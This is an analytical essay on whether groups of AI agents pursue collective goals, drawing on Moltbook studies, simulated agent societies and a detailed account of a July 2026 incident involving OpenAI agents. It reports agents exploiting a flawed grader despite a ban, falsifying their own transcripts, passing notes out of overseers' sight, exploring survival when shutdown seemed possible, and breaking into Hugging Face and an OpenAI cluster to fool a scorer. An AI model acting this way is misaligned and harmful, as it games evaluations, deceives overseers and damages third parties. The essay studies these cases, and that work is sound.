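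Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obeyed firm limits and explicit steps but ignored general advice. For example, the instructions had long encouraged upvoting, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only after upvoting became a checklist step, and then only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. The changes are good evidence that instructions shaped what agents did, but poor evidence of a collective goal, because none of these results shows agents finding another way to preserve an outcome that a new rule had disrupted.

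### Did the agents influence one another?

Most conversations on Moltbook were shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of authors never returned to the threads they had started, and that only 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) describe "interaction without influence". They found that agents ignored feedback and did not adapt the content of their posts to the agents they interacted with.

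They also found that the average meaning of a day's posts soon became almost constant, although individual posts remained very different. An average over tens of thousands of varied posts will barely move even if nobody is steering the discussion, so its stability does not show that the agents were keeping to a chosen subject.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more influence. After receiving many upvotes, agents posted more, and their posts drifted away from their stated personas. Hostile posts early in a thread also led to more conflict in later replies. The two studies' findings conflict on whether agents respond to feedback. Their findings on content are easier to reconcile, because an agent's posts can drift away from its persona without becoming more like those of the agents it interacts with. The effects may also have other explanations, since an owner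 who notices a popular post may tell the agent to write more, and a provocative subject may make every reply hostile.

Tests found little cooperation. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma that reported a 6.7 percent success rate on cooperative tasks. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents may coordinate when they share a task with consequences, which they did not have on Moltbook. If so, behavior on Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents act when they have work to finish together.

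### How far humans were behind the posts

Moltbook reported about 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of about 88 each. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners wrote the files that specified an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A flaw in the site also let people post directly as any agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous activity from human prompting. Li calculated each agent's *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts divided by their average. Intervals of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while intervals of 0.5, 1 and 10.5 hours give about 1.15. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3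 percent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

Li then traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including Crustafarianism, claims of consciousness and hostility to humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. A security breach had taken the site offline for about 44 hours and forced owners to reconnect their agents. After the restart, the share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51 to 0.18 percent, and the share of anti-human posts from 0.43 to 0.06 percent. Li takes these declines as evidence that the themes needed human effort to keep going, although the declines might also reflect fading novelty or the arrival of new agents.

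Timing is a doubtful sign of autonomy. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and decides whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time, the intervals between its posts have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. An outage can also distort the measure. An agent with eighteen intervals of four hours and one of 44 has a coefficient of about 1.5, so an analyst has to exclude the outage before classifying the agent. A person can also make an agent look autonomous by scheduling prompts at regular times.

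The outage doesn't settle the matter, because Li's account of it is inconsistent. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But Li also says that autonomous agents resumed before human operators returned, to explain why 47.9 percent of authors were autonomous over the following days. Li also had no set of agents whose true status was known.

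Some of the evidence for human control is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the comments in Li's initial dataset, nearly all on one day. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator running scripts, though their comments varied more than one would expect from one source. The timing is strong evidence of coordination, but the goal probably belonged to whoever ran the scripts.

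### What to rule out, and in what order

An analyst should start with the explanations she can check from the log alone, then move to those that need more information. For example, cryptocurrency posts made up 15.1 percent of posts in Moltbook's main community in the week before the rule changes of 25 February and 53.1 percent in the week after, as if the agents had restored something that the earlier ban suppressed.

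1. **Chance.** The analyst compares the pattern with shuffled logs and allows for the number of possible goals she has tried, as she would when searching for a boundary. The rise in cryptocurrency posts involved far too many posts to be a fluke.
2. **Common cause.** She compares agents that had the same model, prompt and rules at the same time. The rise came just as Moltbook changed its rules for everyone, and the proportion of all posts that the site flagged as spam nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.6 percent. The new rules could therefore explain the timing.
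3. **Equilibrium.** She works out what each member would do if it pursued only its own aim. An agent that promotes a coin benefits from posting in the busiest community. It doesn't need to care what share of the posts there concern cryptocurrency.
4. **Human direction.** She looks for the people who wrote the agents' instructions and asks what they stood to gain. This explanation comes last because a person can make a group do almost anything a collective goal would, including work around a ban. Promoters with coins to sell had an obvious reason to do so. But as *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out, Moltbook data cannot show whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated, so an analyst without the owners' instructions may be unable to complete this step.

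## Apparent collective goals in simulated societies of agents

Experimenters who build a simulated society write the agents' instructions, so they know how much human direction there was, whereas outsiders could not read the instructions that Moltbook's users gave their agents. Experimenters can also rerun the same simulation and deliberately disturb it. Even so, it is easy to overestimate how much collective purpose a simulation contains.

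Sometimes the experimenters have put the goal in the prompts, either openly or through a role such as "village elder who wants peace". In other cases, the agents may be re-enacting a human story. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under pressure to survive, points out that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data and can therefore stand in for people. This is useful to social scientists, but agents may also organise a strike or a festival just because their training data describes so many. Re-enactment doesn't rule out a goal, since an agent playing a loyal friend may work hard to be one. But a familiar story gives little guidance in an unfamiliar situation, so experimenters can learn more about whether the agents have a goal by changing the setting until no story fits.

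For any simulated society, it is worth asking whether the prompts contained the goal, whether the agents could have been re-enacting a story, whether the outcome recurred across runs and models, and whether anyone disturbed it.

### A party and a shared lake

In *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 agents lived in a simulated town. Each had a persona and used a record of its experiences to make plans. The experimenters gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days, the agents spread invitations, made new acquaintances, asked each other out and turned up together at the right time. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) calls the cooperation in this town spontaneous, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a user's prompt started the party.

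Nobody scripted the invitations, but the idea of the party came from the prompt, and the agents' training data presumably described thousands of parties. One agent with a plan and several that accept invitations are enough to explain the gathering, much as a few informed members can lead a school of fish. The gathering would be better evidence of a collective goal if, after the host disappeared and the venue closed, the guests found another place and told the others.

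*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a platform with three dilemmas in which agents have to share a resource without using it up. Each simulation has five agents running on the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. The five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month forever. If they take 15 each, the lake recovers only to 50, and taking 10 each the next month would empty it.

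Even with the best model, fewer than 54 percent of groups survived. A failure might mean that the agents didn't care about the resource or that they couldn't foresee how their catches would affect it. To help them foresee this, the experimenters told agents how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink. But this hint makes success harder to interpret, because a group that stays just below the limit may only be following the prompt.

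The experimenters also found that communication was key to success, as one would expect if the agents were coordinating. But each agent also depends on the lake, so conserving it can be in that agent's own interest. When the experimenters disturbed the groups, inequality among the agents grew and cooperation sometimes collapsed, so any goal of preserving the resource was fragile. The platform is still in use, for instance in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

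### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports experiments that didn't give the agents a group goal. In most of them, a program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a "name" from the same ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five encounters and had instructions to maximise its own points. The prompt described a game with one other player and didn't mention a population, so an agent had no way of knowing that there was a group to agree with.

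Every population nevertheless settled on one name. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds, counted for the population as a whole. Populations of 200 also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from 26 names.

A simple mathematical model called the *naming game* reproduces this process without language models. Each simulated agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, and if the hearer has the word too, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it. Widely known words succeed more often and drive out the rest, so exchanges between pairs lead the whole population to agree on a word.

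The naming game predicts that every name has the same chance of winning, but in the experiments some names won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues had Llama 3.1 agents choose between just two names, Q and M, and recorded their choices after different histories.

| Encounter | What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 50.8% |
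| Second | One encounter, averaged over the four possibilities | 48.7% |
| Third | Two encounters, averaged over the eight most likely histories | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent. The bias appears in the third encounter because the agents treat mirror-image histories differently. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful encounters, which made agents still more likely to choose it.

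This *collective bias* has a member-level explanation, though it could easily look like a preference belonging to the group. The responses in the table come from individual agents, and anyone who tests an agent with a range of invented memories can find the bias without building a population. A tester who examined only fresh agents would still miss it, which supports the warning in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may have properties that none of its members has.

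### Overturning an agreement

Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had long agreed on a name and added *committed* agents that always used the other one. The number needed to convert the whole population depended on the model and the name. With Llama 3 70B, 2 percent of the population, or one agent in 48, was enough to overturn the weaker name. With Llama 2 70B, overturning the stronger name took 67 percent, or 16 agents in 24. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

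A population that drops its name because of one dissenter is not defending that name. The populations that held out against much larger minorities are more interesting, because they return to the same state after a perturbation. Ashery and colleagues attribute this to the agents' memories. As a population approaches agreement on the stronger name, its members reach combinations of recent experiences that make them unlikely to try another.

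The group might still be pursuing agreement on a name, whichever name it is. An experimenter could test this by letting agents agree with most of their partners without the whole population agreeing. Suppose half the agents use Q and half use M, and each agent meets a member of its own half 90 percent of the time. An agent that keeps its name gains an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 points per encounter. If it switches alone, it loses an average of 35. Selfish agents should therefore keep their own names, although everyone would get 100 if one half switched. A population that gave up one of the names would be a better candidate for having a collective goal, unless a bias towards the winning name explained the change.

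The experimenters did more than most to rule out re-enactment. They repeated the experiment with two other versions of the prompt and with random six-character strings as names, and biased agreement appeared each time. The rules also favour no name over another, so there was no right answer for an agent to recall. Some learned habits may still have affected the agents' behaviour, because they often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to hurt it. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so the results don't show how a mixed population would behave.

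### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) used a much richer task. As Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical statements in a form a computer could check. Some were simple exercises and others were unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their prompt included a rule against cheating and a warning that it would earn no credit.

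In the first documented run, the agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes, or one every minute and a half. One agent then found a flaw in the automated grader that made it accept worthless proofs. Other agents learned the trick from the library and later from messages. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted "proofs" of the other 34 problems, one every 48 seconds.

The experimenters' breakdown of the agents points away from a collective goal, although the list of solved problems alone would make a good case for one. The agents seemed to want every problem marked as solved, because when proving them became too hard, they found another way to get them marked.

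| Agents | Share | What they did | Goal an observer might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the ban | Clear the list by any means |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used the flaw | Keep up with the cheats |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned, complained or stopped work | Keep the proofs genuine |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Carried on with real proofs | Prove the statements |

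The spread of cheating has a good member-level explanation that doesn't require a common plan. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem locked permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on. Some agents that turned to cheating had also seen others cheat without punishment and concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff. Each agent that cheated could gain from it, whatever it thought of the others, and the library spread the method even if no agent meant to share it.

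The opposition looks more like a joint effort. One agent audited the library and privately warned three others. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it, posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. None of this worked, because nobody was reading the complaints during the run and the agents could not remove a fraudulent proof or penalise another agent.

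The experimenters did not tell the agents to police one another, but they gave all of them a rule against cheating in the prompt and a channel for reporting bugs and grievances. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports that the agents were also told to act like researchers at a scientific conference. People have written a great deal about scientific fraud and those who expose it, so the agents had stories they could imitate. One agent declared the conference "a sham". Another guessed that the organisers had planted the problems as a test of alignment, and an agent that suspects a test may do what it thinks the testers want to see.

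The Next Web and the technology site tbreak report that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke, although all the agents ran on one model. The experimenters could test for re-enactment by putting the same incentives in an unfamiliar setting, such as sorting meaningless symbols, with no conference and no mention of cheating. If some agents still objected to false entries and tried to get them removed, re-enactment would be a less likely explanation.

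### One population, opposed goals

No single goal explains what all the swarm's members did. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it and 24 refused. A model that treats the swarm as one agent, giving each of the 38 the same probability of using the flaw, fits best at 37 percent. Its average log-likelihood is −0.66 nats per agent, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so it predicts each agent's choice only slightly better than a coin toss would.

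The split is more striking because, according to tbreak, the agents had the same weights and core prompt and differed in their randomly assigned mathematical personas. Genewein and colleagues took the extreme case of aligned goals to be copies with the same instructions. Here, differences in persona and in what each agent had seen, along with chance, were enough to put copies on opposite sides.

An investigator could test the exploiters and the whistleblowers separately for a collective goal. She could remove the whistleblower that first raised the alarm and see whether others took over its audit. To test the exploiters, she could repair the grader halfway through. If they went back to honest proofs, the flaw had only been a shortcut. If they divided up the search for another flaw, they would be a better candidate for a collective with a goal of its own.

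The results of cutting off communication would be hard to interpret. As The Indian Express explains, the exploit spread through the same channels that agents used to detect fraud and organise resistance. Closing the library would slow the spread of the exploit but also hide the evidence from the whistleblowers. If less cheating followed, the investigator couldn't tell whether she had disrupted a collective goal or just kept a useful trick from spreading.

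### The same world on different models

Most simulated societies run on a single model, so it is hard to separate what the group does from what the model tends to do. In May 2026, Emergence AI ran five worlds on its platform Emergence World, each with ten agents for up to 15 days. Four worlds each used one company's models, and the fifth mixed them. Verdict reports that all five had the same starting conditions and the same rules, which prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The table combines figures from Verdict and Fortune (2026).

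| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No violence | All the agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | High disorder |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All ten agents were dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | The run lasted only seven days |

The worlds shared the same rules but had different outcomes. The model is the obvious explanation, but each model had only one world, so some of the difference could be chance. For example, an early killing might start a feud that would not occur in another run.

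The Claude world looks the most like a society with a shared purpose. Its agents cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, with 98 percent approval. But agents that approve nearly everything would produce the same record whether or not they shared a goal. An experimenter could test this by submitting two incompatible proposals, such as spending the same money on a library and on a clinic. If both passed easily, the votes would reflect agreeableness more than a common aim. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) adds that the agents were assigned roles, such as scientist, explorer and architect, so some of what they pursued came from their instructions.

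In September, Emergence AI released results from a follow-up simulation with planned disturbances. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven identical worlds, each running on different models for 16 days. The experimenters exposed these worlds to phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents accepted false information without checking it. When they thought humans might shut the experiment down, they explored ways to survive.

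Stories about machines that resist being switched off are very common, so the agents in the last result could plausibly have been re-enacting them, even though their behavior resembles a collective goal of survival. The disturbances were also better suited to testing how easily agents could be misled than to testing whether they would restore a disrupted outcome.

Larger populations are becoming common, but size alone doesn't make a simulation more informative. SwarmWorld had 200 agents, but they all had the same assignment. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes about ten thousand research agents under a few hundred lead agents, with explicit rules for roles, review and sharing computing power. It assumes that a large population will acquire some organisation whether or not anyone designs it. That may be true, but a designed society can't test it, because the designers have already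 supplied the organisation.

### How much copying can explain

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) presents a member-level baseline for a real population. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit some small German wikis and used them to exchange questions and answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Even so, the population developed busy meeting places, fashions in usernames and local writing conventions.

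The baseline for meeting places has one adjustable number. Whenever a simulated agent changes pages, it creates a new one with probability 0.26. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and goes to the page where that edit was made. Each new edit joins this list, so agents keep going to pages that are already busy.

| Agents that met on a page | Share of pages in the model | Share of pages on the wiki |
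|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The match is impressive because 0.26 is the observed rate of creating pages, and the researchers didn't adjust it to fit the table. In their model of usernames, each agent builds a name from three pieces, inventing a piece 7 percent of the time and otherwise copying one from the last 30 names. The model also produces 252 different pieces, close to the actual 256. But the researchers chose the 7 percent partly to match this number, so this match is weaker evidence than the match to the shape of the whole distribution.

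The models contain no goal, yet they reproduce much of what might make the population look like an organised community. They don't explain why the agents posted answers for one another at all. A claim that these agents had a collective goal would have to rest on that choice or on how they responded when someone interfered, not on their shared names and meeting places.

### A design for a convincing simulation

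Suppose 200 agents run small workshops that draw on a shared reservoir. Their instructions are only to make goods, and no prompt mentions maintaining the reservoir's level. To make re-enactment less likely, the experimenters call the water "K" and leave out anything that resembles a drought or a village. Fifty agents come from each of four model families, and the experimenters also run worlds with only one family.

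The researchers first show single agents many invented situations, and find that an agent uses 0.01*L* units of K a day when the level of K is *L*. Together, 200 agents use 2*L* units a day. If 120 units flow in every day, this individual behavior alone should make the level settle at 60, so finding it there is no evidence of a collective goal.

The experimenters write down what this baseline predicts for two disturbances before they try either.

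| Disturbance | Members acting separately | A group that maintains 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow falls to 80 units a day | Level settles at 40 | Level returns to 60 |
| 50 agents leave and inflow stays at 120 | Level settles at 80 | Level returns to 60 |

The second disturbance helps rule out general thrift as the explanation, because the remaining agents would have to use more K to bring the level down. If the level returned to 60 in both cases, in repeated runs and with several model families, the baseline would have failed in a way we would expect if the agents had a collective goal. The experimenters could then freeze the agents' messages to test whether the recovery depended on communication.

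A failure to return to 60 would be less conclusive, since the agents might be trying to return and doing it badly. Anthropic observes that agents still do poorly when they have to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. The experimenters should therefore also run a world in which they openly give the agents a target of 60. If the agents can't maintain it even then, their failure in the original world is only weak evidence about what they were pursuing.

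*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) points out that a simulated group's behaviour is closely linked to its composition, while most studies look at typical agents and overall behaviour. The experimenters should therefore record each agent's use of K as well as the level. After inflow falls to 80, the level could stay at 60 because all 200 agents cut their use from 0.6 to 0.4 units a day, or because 100 agents cut theirs to 0.2 while the other 100 carried on at 0.6. In the second case, any goal of maintaining the level would belong to the 100 that cut back. If those 100 all came from the same two model families, the next step would be to test single agents from those families again, this time with a lower inflow.

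## A real case: the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody planned this as an experiment, so it had no comparison group or prediction written down in advance. But the agents left far more evidence than a deployed network normally does, including the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI.

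### From an impossible task to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 percent of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

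An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Late on 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help in a software repository that all the agents shared. Other agents found it, and within a few hours more than 50 were using the repository as a message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had, but hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool it.

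Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer. They got into its systems using credentials exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an offshoot of the effort to trick the scorer.

When the attack began to grow rapidly, 533 active agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90 percent of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon, 11 July, about 60 percent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

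Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's central coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they don't know why. The attack had also produced little that would help to trick the scorer. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### How the agents organised themselves

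The agents divided up the work. Some looked for credentials, others investigated software flaws, and others mainly coordinated.

About ten hours after an agent started the main board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that could be traced back to the successor. But its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent on 11 July, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

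To avoid interfering with one another, the agents marked messages HOLD, VETO or STOP and named owners for shared resources. In one case, a team needed a file that had disappeared, and the file's owner did not respond. A teammate looked at how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded its own copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone.

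These arrangements didn't always work. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none did. Some agents ignored requests to pause, or overwrote one another's work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Some conventions spread by copying. At least two agents separately thought of setting up a personal mailbox for replies. Nobody used the first mailbox, but the second received messages, and other agents later copied the idea. As on the German wikis, agents can copy each other without sharing a goal, but copying does not explain why an agent would take over an absent teammate's job.

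### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

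Three people could not read anywhere near all the material, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents in the incident coordinated, which would make a collective goal look more likely than it was.

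At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained falsified entries. Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what caused their behaviour. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) treats it as a record of the reasons that agents gave, which may differ from the actual causes.

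Two other gaps matter more for deciding whether the agents had a collective goal. The investigators could not experiment on the model behind the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. They also worked with transcripts chosen for their connection to the board or the attack. Transcripts of agents that never found the board would have shown how an isolated agent behaves when its task is impossible. Without them, it is hard to tell how much the group changed its members' behaviour.

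### One goal or many similar ones

The best evidence for a collective goal is that agents worked on projects that could not help them individually. Some ran experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended, and others risked crashing their runs to learn something useful to the rest. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and later tried to delay it. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent seems to have gone ahead. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

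The member-level explanation is that each agent had a selfish reason to join the search for a way to get the scorer to accept its flags. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. If the July runs covered the whole test, a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents on the board were therefore mostly stuck. Stuck agents all wanted their flags accepted, and a single method could work for all of them.

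The agents' stated motives largely fit this explanation. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, but the figures suggest that most agents joined for reasons connected with their own tasks.

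The agents' training might explain why they shared discoveries so freely, which self-interest alone doesn't. According to Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when its models generalised from multi-agent training to settings where they were supposed to work alone.

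An agent with this training may be inclined to answer requests and accept assignments before it sees the board, so its cooperation is weak evidence that the group gave it a new goal. But the training doesn't rule out a collective goal, because agents that have learned to cooperate may be better at forming a group that pursues one.

The sacrifices are less puzzling given how little the volunteers had to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen their flag by an unintended route, because they thought the scorer would reject them whatever they did next. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose. One agent with a large budget gave up its run after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An agent that expects to fail anyway needs to care only slightly about others to volunteer.

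However, a group that wanted as many of its members as possible to pass would also choose volunteers with little to lose, so these cases fit both explanations. The choices of agents with good prospects would be more informative. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of passing, and running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would lose half a pass and gain three. A group maximising passes would therefore want the agent to run the experiment, while an agent that cared mainly about its own task would refuse.

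The closest real case is the agent that first proposed these experiments on the scorer. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its task at more than 10 percent, decided the likely benefit was too small and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting. This one case favours the member-level explanation only slightly, because the agent also thought the agents already had enough evidence on the main question, and a loyal member of a group might have cancelled for that reason.

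### A swarm, a tribe or an institution

Willison, who blogs about software and AI, calls the group an "agent swarm". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, objects that members of a swarm respond mainly to their neighbours, like birds in a flock. He thinks the agents worked as a tribe, because they shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and created lasting institutions.

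Morris is right that following their neighbours does not explain how agents handed projects to successors. But he says this behaviour emerged spontaneously, which is doubtful if OpenAI had trained the agents to work together. Understanding AI defends the word "swarm" on the grounds that the agents were mostly clones. If so, their common origin explains some of their similar behaviour without assuming that they formed a tribe.

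Grinbaum argues that the agents created an institution, which he calls "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board. It lasted even as individual agents came and went, and agents treated its rules and commitments as reasons to act. He thinks the Board had less agency than a corporation, because it had no clear membership and no unified way of making decisions. He also describes how journalists turned many separate actions into a story with a single protagonist.

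This is probably the most accurate of the three descriptions, but it doesn't show whether the group had a goal. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which constrain the people who create them, and a market can do this without pursuing a goal.

### Testing the group against five criteria

If a collective goal requires only that a group adjust its behaviour to bring about an outcome, then for a few days these agents probably had the collective goal of getting the scorer to accept their flags. Each agent pursuing its own task would also explain most of what they did. The record doesn't show whether the group would have kept pursuing the goal after its members no longer needed it for their own tasks.

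| Criterion | What the record shows | What would have made the evidence stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A clear boundary | Contradicts it | The same set of agents acting together throughout |
| Representation of a common aim | Supports it | A statement of the group's aim that members followed even when their own aims differed |
| Equifinality | Supports it weakly | Success at fooling the scorer by more than one route |
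| Survival of turnover | Supports it until 11 July; unclear afterwards | Removing only the coordinators |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | Supports it for tactics; silent about the goal itself | Changing what the agents needed in order to pass |

The collective has several plausible boundaries. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out. For the 1,200, the most plausible common goal is tricking the scorer. For the 700, attacking Hugging Face was mainly a means to that goal, so the attack doesn't show that they wanted to harm the company.

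The collective's beginning and end are just as hard to identify. More agents found the board after 13 July and adopted its conventions. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but this fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated. Counting these later agents as members would make the collective last longer and might change which goal fits it best. Small teams working on the same task had much clearer boundaries than the whole group.

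There is good evidence that members represented a common aim. Messages and assignments described the problem with the scorer, and the first coordinator explained it to its successor. The agents' belief about the scorer was false, but it still guided hundreds of them, as a representation should under List and Pettit's conditions. However, any agent could have reached the same conclusion by reading the paper, and the group had no agreed procedure for changing its aim or settling disagreements about it. This is stronger evidence that many members shared a goal than that the group had a goal of its own.

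Agents built message boards more than once and by different methods, which at first looks like strong evidence of equifinality. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that they had been leaving notes for one another since May. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July, and the notes were erased when OpenAI rebuilt the repository. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents then recreated the board "through a completely different mechanism".

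The agents behind the new boards came from runs that started on 7 July, after the old board had gone. The agent that opened the main board was looking for help with its own task and did not know that other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents that rebuilt the board had been trained while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned to leave notes. Similar agents with similar problems repeatedly reached the same solution, which looks like a group repairing damage but doesn't require a group that lasted from one board to the next.

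The agents also tried several approaches to tricking the scorer and switched between them as each became more or less likely to work. We would expect this from a group pursuing a goal. But none of the approaches had succeeded by 13 July, so the group had not reached the same end state by different routes.

Projects continued after individual members left. The first experiments on the scorer largely stopped after the morning of 9 July. The successor then assigned new agents to the work, and they recruited others. Early on 11 July, one of these recruits obtained part of the information they wanted.

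The mass exit on 12 July is a poor substitute for a knockout test of whether the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary agents disappeared too. Total activity would have fallen even if every remaining agent had kept working at the same rate, so activity per remaining agent would be a better measure. On 13 July, another agent became an important coordinator and much of the effort shifted back to OpenAI's own repository. This could have been the start of a recovery, but Hugging Face cut off access the same day, so we can't tell whether the agents could have rebuilt the attack there.

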